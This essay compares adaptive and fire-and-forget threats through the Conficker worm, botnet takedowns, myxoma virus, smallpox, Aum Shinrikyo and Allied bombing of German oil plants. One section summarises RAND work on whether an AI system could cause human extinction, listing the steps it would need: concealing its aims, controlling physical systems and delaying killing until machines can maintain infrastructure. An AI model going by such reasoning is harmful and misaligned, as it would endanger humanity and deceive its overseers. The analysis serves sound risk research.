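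In January 2009, defenders began registering the domain names on the worm's lists. The company Support Intelligence was paying to register about 500 a day, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. On 3 February, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the companies that manage endings such as .com and .info met in Atlanta. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the coalition soon became the Conficker Working Group. When it went public on 12 February, it had registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

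Four days later, the operators released a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain name. Within weeks, researchers identified another version, most of it rewritten. It was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 endings, most of them national ones such as India's .in. Infected machines could also find each other and pass on updates directly, and blocking domain names could not stop this *peer-to-peer* channel.

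The operators still had to get the new version onto machines running the old ones. Some machines upgraded on 5 March. The working group then failed to register two names, on 10 and 17 March, through human error, and more machines upgraded on those days. The operators eventually moved nearly a million computers to the new version.

That left the defenders less than three weeks to win over the managers of more than 100 national domain endings. Most agreed, but a few said that their countries' rules did not allow it, and some would not block names without a court order. On 1 April, while television news warned of disaster, the group blocked every name and nothing happened. About a week later the operators instead used the peer-to-peer channel to install a spam program and *scareware*, fake antivirus software that frightens people into paying for it. This last version of the worm removed itself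 on 3 May, and the operators released no more.

The longer list made the defenders much more likely to miss a name. If they missed one name in 10,000 at random, a list of 250 names a day would give them a 97.5 per cent chance of getting through a day without a miss, and a little less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through a month. With 50,000 names a day, their chance of getting through a single day would be less than 1 per cent. But each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would have reached about one machine in a hundred that day. Some members of the working group thought that the long list was a decoy to use up their time, and that the peer-to-peer channel was the real threat.

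The exchange supports the claim that adaptation makes countermeasures fail more often. Blocking 250 names was an almost complete defence against the first two versions but did nothing against the peer-to-peer channel. The exchange also supports the claim that an active adversary reveals information about itself. The operators had written 1 April into the code, and SRI published an analysis of the new version by 8 March, so the defenders knew their deadline and could generate the lists in advance. Several defenders said that an analysis that took six months would have come far too late.

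### Containment without cleanup

The working group thought its biggest success was keeping the operators from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure was never cleaning the infected machines. A year after the first release, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried one of the first two versions. The upgraded version was on far fewer computers, falling from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

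The defenders had pointed the blocked names at their own servers, which logged every infected machine that made contact. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these logs to follow the infection in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They fitted a curve in two parts to each country:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) before the peak

bots(t) = H·e^(−γ(t − tP)) after the peak

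In the first part, infections grow at rate r, and growth slows as they approach a ceiling K, the number of machines open to infection. Growth reaches its midpoint at t0. In the second part, infections fall from a peak of H at time tP by a constant fraction γ each week. The median γ was 0.009, equivalent to a fall of 37 per cent a year, which halves the number of infections about every 18 months. In the slowest countries, infections fell by about 23 per cent a year.

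Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the operators' last update. Asghari and colleagues think the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. After six years, nearly a million computers were still infected. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, gives an estimate of up to 500,000 infected computers a decade after the worm's release.

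Conficker survived for years mainly because people did not patch or clean their computers. Its operators were active for less than five months, and after that it was in effect a fire-and-forget weapon. Their adaptations did help it last, since it kept spreading to new machines through the routes they added in December 2008.

Even a worm with fixed code could undo repairs. Someone who saved files to an infected USB stick, cleaned the computer and plugged the stick back in would reinstall the worm, and companies could reinfect whole networks this way. A passive threat can therefore undo repairs if it survives somewhere the repairers forget to look. Unlike an active adversary, though, it does not change its hiding places, so a careful company needs to learn them only once.

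Countries with national anti-botnet centres to help people clean their machines, such as Germany and Australia, did not get rid of Conficker visibly faster than others. Asghari and colleagues suggest that internet providers may have left the infected machines alone because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. That would have been a mistake, because the machines were open to other attackers. About 15 per cent of the infections in GameoverZeus, a later criminal botnet, shared an internet address with a Conficker infection. The figure was 6 per cent when the researchers matched addresses day by day.

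### Who limited Conficker's harm?

The known damage from all this was small. Asghari and colleagues write that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program at $50 to $100 each, and that in 2011 police in several countries arrested people associated with the $72 million scareware ring behind it. Ukraine's security service said the gang also used the scareware to install a virus that stole banking details, according to the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security. The US Department of Justice put losses at more than $74 million, but that figure is for an operation against more than one ring. Conficker's share could be well below either total. None of these figures includes the cost of cleaning machines or the nights and weekends that volunteers spent on the defence.

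Conficker's damage may have stayed low because the defenders contained it or because the operators never wanted to do more. Only the first explanation would make Conficker evidence that a coalition can contain an adaptive adversary.

The timing favours the second reading. SRI estimated that 1 to 1.5 million computers had the worm by late December 2008. The defenders did not block its domain names systematically until February, but the operators did very little with the botnet before then. In April, the operators had a working channel that the defenders could not block, and they used it for scareware and spam for about a month. The Rendon Group notes that the worm's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Members of the working group said that a determined operator would have found a gap in their blocking.

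The journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about Conficker, has long taken a similar view. He said on the radio programme Fresh Air that its creators could have used it to destroy the internet and had chosen not to. According to Bekker's summary, Bowden later explained that Ukrainian criminals wanted a platform for theft and got a botnet so large that it alarmed security experts worldwide and became "too hot to use". Bowden drew on a 2015 article in a restricted US government journal and acknowledges that some experts disagree.

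The defenders still deserve some of the credit. They cut the operators off from the great majority of infected machines, and the part of the botnet still within the operators' reach shrank. The attention that made Conficker too risky to use also came partly from the defenders, along with Microsoft's $250,000 reward for information leading to an arrest. The operators held back partly in response to the defence, much as some armed groups respond to threats and offers.

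The harm probably stayed low more because of the operators' aims than because of the blocking. Thieves who want a steady income have little reason to wreck the machines that provide it or to attract police attention. An operator who wanted destruction would have faced almost no opposition in December and January. Conficker is therefore weak evidence about whether defenders could contain an adaptive opponent with worse intentions.

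### Botnets that came back

A botnet stays suppressed only while someone keeps blocking it. In late 2008, authorities took down the control servers of Srizbi, then one of the largest sources of spam. The security firm FireEye registered the domain names that Srizbi's infected machines would try next, but after about two weeks the cost became too high, and the operators regained control. The Conficker coalition had this failure in mind when it asked ICANN to waive the fees. Even so, its members reported burnout, and some managers of country-code domains said they would stop blocking names for the upgraded version.

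Police went further against Emotet, whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. In January 2021, forces from several countries took over its control servers, and that April they used the servers to remove the software from victims' computers. The Conficker group had never managed to clean up infected machines. Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines it already controlled, and the rebuilt network was soon sending malicious email again. Emotet could return because enough of the people who knew how to build and sell it were still free and had partners willing to help them start again.

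The stopping rate h counts only endings that last, so it excludes both takedowns, which interrupted Srizbi for about two weeks and Emotet for ten months. Ten months without a large criminal botnet is valuable, but counting the January raid as the end of Emotet would have overestimated h. Returning also took the attackers some effort. Srizbi's operators got their old machines back once FireEye stopped paying, whereas Emotet's had to rebuild on machines that someone else had infected.

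### Fast harm and slow harm

In the severity model, the average harm becomes infinite once the stopping rate, h, falls to the growth rate, g. At the pace of Conficker's first night, defenders would have had to end the outbreak within about four hours on average to keep h above g. The Atlanta meeting took place more than ten weeks later. No plausible coalition works within hours, so none could keep h above g against a fast worm.

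A worm usually stops growing because it runs out of vulnerable machines. A thousand infected computers, doubling every three hours, become a million in 30 hours. Conficker had reached only 1 to 1.5 million after five weeks, so its growth must have slowed sharply within days. After that slowdown, total harm is roughly the number of machines the worm can reach times the harm done to each, so evading countermeasures increases the total only if it lets the worm reach more machines or do more harm to each.

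NotPetya did far more damage per infected machine than Conficker. Maersk's losses of $250 million to $300 million were between $4,000 and $7,000 per infected PC. If Conficker caused the whole $72 million of scareware losses, on at least 5 million machines, it cost at most about $14 per machine. The comparison is rough, since a shipping company's PCs matter more than those in most homes and the Conficker figure leaves out cleanup, but the gap is a factor of several hundred, large enough to hold despite considerable error. NotPetya did most of its damage within a day, without adapting, and cost Maersk alone more than three times what the scareware buyers lost.

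Stopping a fixed worm quickly made a difference with WannaCry because the researcher found the kill switch while the worm was still spreading. Emotet, by contrast, grew slowly enough for police to plan a raid, and its harm built up for as long as its operators had access to victims' machines. Adaptation should matter most under those conditions, and Emotet's return fits that expectation.

A handful of famous outbreaks can't show which kind of malware does more harm overall. Victims notice when a wiper destroys their data, but damage estimates may never include years of quiet theft by an operator. The Rendon Group cites one researcher's view that some other malware was doing far more tangible damage than Conficker at the time.

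Persistence and severity did not go together in these cases, largely because of what the operators wanted. Machines infected with Conficker would run any program that carried the right signature, including a wiper. In March 2009, Phillip Porras of SRI said that Conficker would at best be used as a lasting platform for fraud, and at worst as a weapon able to disrupt whole countries and the internet itself.

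## Pathogens: spread and evolution without planning

A released pathogen is the standard example of catastrophic misuse of a fire-and-forget weapon. It copies itself, as a computer worm does, and can evolve, without planning, to become more or less deadly as it spreads. Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024) quotes Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny, who called the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary" and warned that thinking adversaries might design far deadlier pathogens. But after release, the designer can no longer adapt the attack without watching the results and trying again.

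Without a designer, the coronavirus evolved into variants that infected many vaccinated people, although the vaccines still prevented most deaths. Smallpox is the clearest case of a virus that did not evolve to evade vaccination.

### Why smallpox did not escape its vaccine

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

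The smallpox vaccine was a live relative of the smallpox virus, and it trained the immune system to recognise many parts of that virus. The immune system could therefore still recognise a mutant with one altered part, and smallpox mutated slowly. As a result, one vaccine worked against every strain, and its protection lasted for years. Influenza, by contrast, changes so much that manufacturers update its vaccine every year.

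Smallpox was also easy to find, because most people who caught it developed a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture. It infected only humans, so no animal could bring it back. People passed it on mainly after they fell ill, and vaccination could still protect someone a few days after exposure. The virus stayed much the same during the campaign, but health workers changed their method. They at first tried to vaccinate whole populations, then concentrated on finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, which ended outbreaks with much less vaccine.

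A human opponent could have avoided the villages where health workers were searching, or waited for them to leave. Smallpox came back only by accident, when it escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Quarantine and vaccination stopped it after one more case. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus. If somebody released it now, even unchanged, it would spread more easily than in 1977 because most people alive today have never had the vaccine.

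### Two rabbits in France

The best record of a deadly virus evolving after release is that of myxoma virus in rabbits. The virus causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit. In the European rabbit it causes myxomatosis, and the strain that scientists released in Australia killed about 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) review how the virus evolved after that release in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*.

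Australia had hundreds of millions of rabbits, which ruined crops and pasture. Between March and November 1950, scientists tested the myxoma virus on them at five sites in the Murray Valley. It spread poorly and seemed to die out, as it had in earlier trials, but in December it reappeared. Floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, and within months they had carried the virus across much of south-eastern Australia. It killed at least tens of millions of rabbits, and some places lost 99 to 100 per cent of them.

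In June 1952, a landowner at Maillebois in north-western France inoculated two wild rabbits with myxoma virus to clear his estate of rabbits. The virus spread through western Europe, partly because other people carried it to new places, including Britain in 1953. Wild rabbits declined by 90 to 95 per cent in France and by about 99 per cent in Britain. Europeans tried hard to stop the disease, but all their efforts failed, even though nobody was adapting the virus to get around the control measures.

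Myxoma is strong evidence that a fire-and-forget weapon can be extremely severe, but it also shows how erratic one can be. Much the same virus had died out in several trials before 1950. With nobody there to try again, the outcome of each release depended on conditions such as rain and mosquitoes.

### Selection for spread

Slightly milder strains of myxoma virus dominated in Australia within two years, even though people kept releasing virulent virus, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. These strains still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits. They spread better because mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on living rabbits, and rabbits that survived longer than the 10 to 12 days typical of the original strain infected more mosquitoes. The mildest strains also did badly, because the rabbit's immune system soon controlled them.

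Roy Anderson and Robert May turned this trade-off into a calculation, which *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes. In a simple version, an infected rabbit infects others at rate β per day, dies of the disease at rate α and recovers at rate γ. The average number of rabbits it infects is

R = β / (α + γ)

Anderson and May treated β as the same for all strains. Lowering α should then always help a strain spread, but the data showed that strains that killed fewer rabbits also cleared up faster in the survivors, which means a higher γ. Some invented rates show the effect:

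| Strain | Death rate α (per day) | Recovery rate γ (per day) | Share of rabbits killed | Average infectious period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.10 | 0 | 100% | 10 days |
| Intermediate | 0.03 | 0.01 | 75% | 25 days |
| Mild | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 10 days |

The intermediate strain infects two and a half times as many rabbits as either of the others, so it displaces them, even though it kills three-quarters of its hosts. Deaths affect R only by shortening the infectious period. The real outcome was similar. For about 30 years, the most common Australian strains were ones that killed 70 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits.

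### The rabbits' partial recovery

The rabbits also evolved resistance. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits after successive outbreaks and infected them with the same test strain. The share that died fell from 90 per cent to 26 per cent over seven annual outbreaks, or about seven rabbit generations. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined 37 such trials and found that resistance rose quickly for 10 years, levelled off for another 10 to 15, and then rose again.

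This resistance explains why rabbit numbers partly recovered. In the early 1990s, they were still at perhaps 5 per cent of their pre-1950 level in Australia's farmland and 25 per cent in its drier rangelands.

People were partly responsible for that. From 1968, Australians released European rabbit fleas to help spread the virus, and the fleas carried it to young rabbits in winter, when the disease was especially deadly. Rabbit numbers, which had been rising, fell again. They were recovering again when a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, brought them back down in the 1990s. The myxoma virus was a fire-and-forget weapon, but the people fighting the rabbits were an adaptive, persistent adversary because they tracked the rabbits' growing resistance and added new methods, which twice reversed a recovery.

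Britain's experience complicates this, because the fleas were there from the start and rabbit numbers did not rise sharply until about 1990, nearly four decades after the virus arrived. A hazard with no planner can therefore hold a population down for as long as a determined campaign can. Resistance also developed more slowly in Britain. Cooke and colleagues suggest that so few rabbits survived flea-borne disease that most of those that bred had never been infected, so they had no resistance to pass on.

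### When a disease does not become milder

The later history of myxoma virus contradicts its reputation as proof that new diseases grow mild with time. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) infected ordinary laboratory rabbits with five strains collected in 2012. With three of the strains, every rabbit died or became so ill that the researchers put it down within 13 days. The modern strains they tested were less deadly in a breed with some natural resistance.

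The researchers propose that newer strains spread better because they cause less inflammation in the skin, which lets the virus build up there for longer. In some strains, the weakened immune response also allows bacteria to overrun the body. The high death rate would then be a side effect of selection for spread. Kerr and colleagues see an arms race in which the rabbits' resistance drove the virus to become more virulent. Cooke and colleagues doubt that it was strictly an arms race, because resistance rose in steps. Those steps match the arrival of fleas and changes in the food supply better than they match a steady contest between virus and host.

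Experiments with fleas and wild rabbits further weaken the case that evolution favors milder strains. Fleas transmitted the virus best from rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that survived were poor sources of infection, whichever strain they had.

Selection also has little effect on deaths that come after a host has infected others. A RAND study of how the United States could withstand biological threats includes a "silent" scenario, in which a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. Such a pathogen could be very lethal and still spread almost as widely. In another of RAND's scenarios, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, so it depends less on its hosts staying alive.

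A countermeasure can also make a pathogen worse. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, keep birds alive without stopping them from spreading the virus. Experiments have shown that this allows the spread of strains that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to be passed on.

Even when selection favours milder strains, they may spread too late to save most victims. Myxoma had killed most of the rabbits it reached before milder strains took over. People would evolve genetic resistance more slowly than rabbits did, because seven generations took the rabbits about seven years and would take people about 175. Human survivors would have to rely on medicine and on keeping apart.

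### Aum Shinrikyo's repeated attempts

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did plan, and it kept trying. Nielsen (2025) recounts some of its history in *ASI existential risk*. Founded in 1987, the cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. It predicted an apocalypse that only its members would survive. After the cult tried and failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders began trying to bring the apocalypse about. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought an Australian sheep station to look for uranium.

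The cult tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and anthrax in 1993, and neither attempt is known to have killed anyone. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994, members released it in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were about to rule in a land dispute, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, they attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

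Changing weapons took the cult from no known deaths to about twenty. But none of its weapons spread from person to person, so the harm could not multiply after an attack, and each new attack had to start from nothing, however persistent the attackers were. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 study and found that the cult's rigid hierarchy made it easy to start weapons projects but distorted its judgement of how well they were going. Such distortion makes it harder for a group to admit why an attack failed and correct the next one.

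Staying active also exposed the cult. On 1 January 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near its main compound. The leaders then ordered most of their sarin destroyed. They ordered the subway attack in March because they expected a police raid, and their chemists made the sarin in a hurry. The raids began two days after the attack. Members still at large attempted another attack in May, which failed. Police arrested the leader, Shoko Asahara, that month.

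The police were slow to stop the cult. Nearly five years passed between its first attempt and the raids, and nine months between the Matsumoto and subway attacks. A more competent group might have done far more harm in that time. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend's claim that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Such totals assume that every dose reaches a victim, which no real attack comes near, but they suggest that shortage of material was not the cult's main problem.

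### Could one release end humanity?

Aum's leaders expected some people to survive. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND set aside whether an AI system would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could. Their starting hypothesis was that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

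The nuclear war scenario did not refute the hypothesis. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

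A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. He and his colleagues judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality. To kill everyone, an AI system would also have to find and infect the communities that cut themselves off, or kill them in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and "cannot rule out the possibility".

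Geoengineering was the clearest route to extinction. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could heat the Earth enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, and they would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat but was unsure how AI would be instrumental.

Vermeer lists four things an AI system would have to do to cause human extinction: aim at it, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support. The last may be the hardest, since today's data centres and power grids would almost certainly shut down once enough of their workers had died. An AI system that depended on those workers would have the same problem as the first myxoma strain, which killed its hosts too soon.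 It would have to postpone the killing until machines could do the maintenance.

Continuing effort matters at different times in the two scenarios that could end in extinction. With a pathogen, the release would cause most of the deaths, but an active adversary would be needed to kill the last survivors. With the gases, the adversary would have to evade inspectors while it made them, but once it had released enough, it could switch itself off and people would still die. Adaptation can therefore be essential to a catastrophe even when the final stage requires no further action.

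The RAND team also considered combined attacks. A pathogen would not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. Even without a second attack, a small population in a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. After the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI system that took control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. This is a fair criticism of a study that counts only direct killing, but it applies only to adversaries that can respond, because nobody can surrender to a virus. The Dutch example is less helpful on whether control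 would last, because Allied armies liberated the Netherlands within five years, and after a worldwide takeover there might be no outside army to do that.

### Refuges and threats that search

Isolation has worked against a pandemic. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa restricted who could land from ships, and the territory had no influenza deaths. In nearby Western Samoa, where a ship brought the disease ashore, about a fifth of the population died.

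Refuges that are each likely to fail can still give good protection if there are many of them. If each of 100 isolated communities has a 90 per cent chance of catching a lethal disease, independently of the others, the chance that all of them catch it is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

An adversary that searches can try again wherever it failed. If it gets a second attempt at each surviving community, with the same odds, the chance that all 100 are lost rises to 37 per cent, and a third attempt raises it to 90 per cent.

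| Attempts at each surviving community | Chance that a given community is lost | Chance that all 100 are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 99% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |

The calculation leaves out learning, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. It also assumes that the adversary can find and reach every community, which the RAND team doubted.

Refuges can fail against a passive threat too. If all 100 communities receive supplies from the same port, their risks are no longer independent, and an infection from one ship may spread to them all. A pathogen that survives in animals or soil might still be there when people leave the refuges. Waiting longer helps against a disease that dies out, but it gives an adversary that is still searching more time to find the people inside.

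### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen would regard much of this comparison as beside the point. He argues that the main danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, is the power it confers, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". An AI system that discovers how the world works will also discover dangerous things, and people can cheaply remove the safeguards meant to keep those things from users. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill more than 90 per cent of humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that such a technology exists the *vulnerable world hypothesis*.

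Nielsen objects that people who find rogue AI implausible go on to dismiss AI risk altogether, while those who take it seriously focus on controlling AI systems. He thinks better control makes AI products more attractive and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner. He does not say that rogue AI is impossible or that only human misuse matters.

He also accepts that societies usually deal with new technologies by fixing problems as they appear, and that this has mostly worked. But this approach depends on problems arriving slowly enough for institutions to keep up. A recipe for ruin might leave no time to learn from a smaller disaster.

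If Nielsen is right, adaptation adds little to the worst outcomes. A weapon that kills 95 per cent of people before anyone can respond has done nearly all the harm possible, and an operator who stays to outwit the defenders can add at most the last 5 per cent. The myxoma case partly supports him, since a landowner with two rabbits did more damage to his target than Aum's leaders did to theirs in five years of planning. Nielsen cites a Californian strain of the virus that kills nearly all the European rabbits it infects.

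Easy access would also make it less necessary for any one attacker to persist, because others would follow. If a thousand people could each release such a weapon, and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 63 per cent. Their weapons would differ too, so one of them might get past a defence by luck, much as a mutant pathogen does.

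The argument's weak point is that nobody has found a recipe for ruin, as Nielsen says himself. Myxoma spread among rabbits, which could not make a vaccine or close a port. The closest human comparison is smallpox, which people eradicated. For weapons that are severe but stoppable, whether someone is working against the defence still makes a large difference. It also matters for whether the last 5 per cent of people survive, because hundreds of millions of survivors could in time rebuild.

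A RAND report of August 2026 gives some support to the view that defences can keep up. It called the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons potentially catastrophic yet manageable and proposed nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Managing the risk depends on governments, scientists, public health bodies and technology companies developing the safeguards in time.

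## Bombing of German industry, 1943–1945: recovery under repeated attack

A bomb is a fire-and-forget weapon, but the air force that drops it can look at the damage, then pick another target or come back after repairs. In the Second World War, the British and American air forces damaged some German industries and then left them alone for months, but hit others again almost as soon as production restarted. How well each industry recovered is some of the best evidence on whether repairs can hold against an attacker who returns.

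Most of that evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team of civilians and officers that the American Secretary of War set up to study the effects of the bombing. They followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, collected production records and questioned officials such as Albert Speer, the armaments minister. They were judging their own side's campaign, but several of their findings are unflattering to it.

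### Ball bearings: four months to recover

Aircraft, tanks and most other machines need ball bearings, and about half of Germany's came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers severely damaged the plants, and September output fell to 35 per cent of its pre-raid level. On 14 October, 228 bombers severely damaged the plants again. German fighters attacked the bombers beyond the range of their escorts. The Americans lost 62 bombers, more than a quarter of the force, and another 138 returned damaged.

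The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they suspended deep raids without escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. In that time, the Germans gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials, and he began moving production elsewhere. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks. The damage was also less serious than it looked, because the bombs had wrecked the buildings more than the machines inside.

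Output had returned to its earlier level by autumn 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on the industry had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

The Allies bombed the bearing plants again in 1944 and output still recovered, so the pause alone does not explain the recovery. Aircraft factories also recovered, under heavier attack. Bombers dropped 3,636 tons on them in the last week of February 1944 and hit every known aircraft plant in Germany over the following weeks. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. The industry had spare capacity, and its managers split production into small units that were hard to bomb. Repeated attacks achieve little if the defenders have moved the target or can do without it.

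### Oil: raids that followed the repairs

By the spring of 1944, long-range P-51 fighters could escort bombers deep into Germany. The lack of such escorts had stopped the attackers at Schweinfurt. The P-51 pilots also had new orders to seek out German fighters instead of staying beside the bombers. The German air force could no longer put up effective opposition, so the Allies could return to a target more or less when they chose.

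They chose oil. Nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel came from 13 synthetic plants, which made liquid fuel from coal. These were huge, complicated sites that nobody could easily break up and move. Bombers first attacked them on 12 and 28 May, and the main campaign followed the Normandy landings in June. The Survey took these figures from German records:

| 1944 | Synthetic plants, all products (tons per month) | Aviation fuel from synthetic plants (tons per month) |
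|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 316,000 | 175,000 (April) |
| June | 107,000 | – |
| July | – | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

Aviation fuel fell by 97 per cent in five months. The Germans responded as they had with bearings, by appointing an official with overriding priority. Edmund Geilenberg used as many as 350,000 workers to repair and disperse plants and build new ones underground. His crews worked very quickly, but the bombers came back. The Survey recorded a saying attributed to the crews: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again."

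The largest plant, at Leuna, shows the cycle most clearly:

| Attacks in 1944 | Production restarted | Output reached |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About 22 May | Partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | 23 July | 35% on 27 July |
| Seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28% on 20 November, despite a small raid |
| Six heavy attacks in November and December | – | 15% in January 1945 |

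Over the whole campaign, 22 attacks held Leuna's average output to 9 per cent of capacity.

Leuna is better evidence for the effect of repeated attack than any comparison between the oil and bearing industries, which differed in too many ways. Oil plants were harder to disperse, and Leuna alone took 18,000 tons of bombs, against 12,000 for the entire bearing industry. At Leuna, the plant and the repair organisation stayed the same while the gaps between raids varied. While the bombers were supporting the Normandy landings, they left Leuna alone for almost six weeks, and it recovered to three-quarters of capacity. When they came back within eight days in late July, it had reached only about a third. The damage differed from raid to raid, so this is not a clean experiment, but the plant clearly recovered more when the gap was longer.

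### The arithmetic of repair and return

Suppose a repair takes R days on average and the next strike comes D days after the plant restarts. Each cycle then lasts D + R days, and the plant runs for D of them:

share of time running = D / (D + R)

If repairs take 30 days (R) and each new strike comes 10 days after the plant restarts (D), the plant runs 25 per cent of the time. After a single strike, it would be shut for 30 days and run for 92 per cent of the year.

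So far, though, the losses from repeated strikes simply add up. The attacker strikes about nine times a year, and each strike causes the same 30-day loss as a single strike would. Three complications make repeated attacks more damaging than the same number of isolated strikes.

The first is stocks. If users of the plant's product have 60 days' supply stored, a single 30-day outage does them no harm. Under repeated attack, their stocks run out after 70 days, and every later outage affects them in full. German factories got through the bearing shortage partly by drawing on stocks. Oil consumption exceeded production from May 1944, and within six months the reserves were nearly gone.

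Plants also restart slowly. In June 1943, American bombers hit a synthetic rubber plant at Hüls. It closed for a month, took three months to get back to 72 per cent of capacity, and took seven to recover fully. If output rose steadily from zero after the plant reopened, it would have reached only about 12 per cent of capacity after ten days. Further raids, each ten days after the plant reopened, would have held average output to about 1.5 per cent, far below the 25 per cent in the simple formula. This helps explain Leuna's 9 per cent. Leuna produced something on nearly three-quarters of the days between 12 May and 28 July, but seldom ran long enough to produce much.

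Finally, repairs use up parts and people. If spare parts run out and waiting for new ones raises R from 30 days to 180, the plant runs about 5 per cent of the time, and two strikes a year keep it idle for longer than nine did before. If defenders instead get better at repairs and cut R to 10 days, the plant runs half the time, and the attacker has to strike every 20 days to hold it to that level.

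### Did the attackers need to watch?

Those numbers would be the same for an attacker who bombed every 40 days without looking, as long as every repair took exactly 30. Watching helps when repair times vary. Suppose half the repairs take 10 days and half take 50. An attacker who waits for each restart and strikes ten days later still keeps the plant running only 25 per cent of the time. One who bombs every 40 days regardless allows 30 days of production after each quick repair, and sometimes wastes a raid on a plant that is still shut. If each raid starts the repair afresh, the plant runs 37.5 per cent of the time under the same number of raids.

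It is uncertain how closely Allied commanders followed the repairs. The air forces regularly photographed targets, and the Survey reports that bombers attacked the oil plants again as soon as production resumed. But it does not say that photographs of repairs determined the dates. At Leuna, bombers struck five times between 24 August and 7 October while the plant was shut, so they did not always wait for a restart. Hitting a plant before it can restart may be the better strategy when bombers are plentiful, and it requires less information. Persistence probably contributed more to the result than precise timing did.

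### What the defenders did, and what it cost them

The Germans hid Leuna under a smoke screen that the Survey called highly effective. They also surrounded it with at least 1,700 anti-aircraft guns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell*. Batteries usually had 6 to 12 guns, according to the magazine, but some at Leuna had up to 36, which together could fill a chosen patch of sky with shells. Bombing was less accurate at Leuna than at other targets, partly because the attackers were so anxious to keep the plant shut that they flew in bad weather.

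*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical* (2012), a blog page on the raids, attributes most of the stoppages at Leuna and another plant, Ludwigshafen, to broken utility lines. Replacing electric cables, water mains, sewers and steam pipes took little material but a great deal of labour, and the lost production added up.

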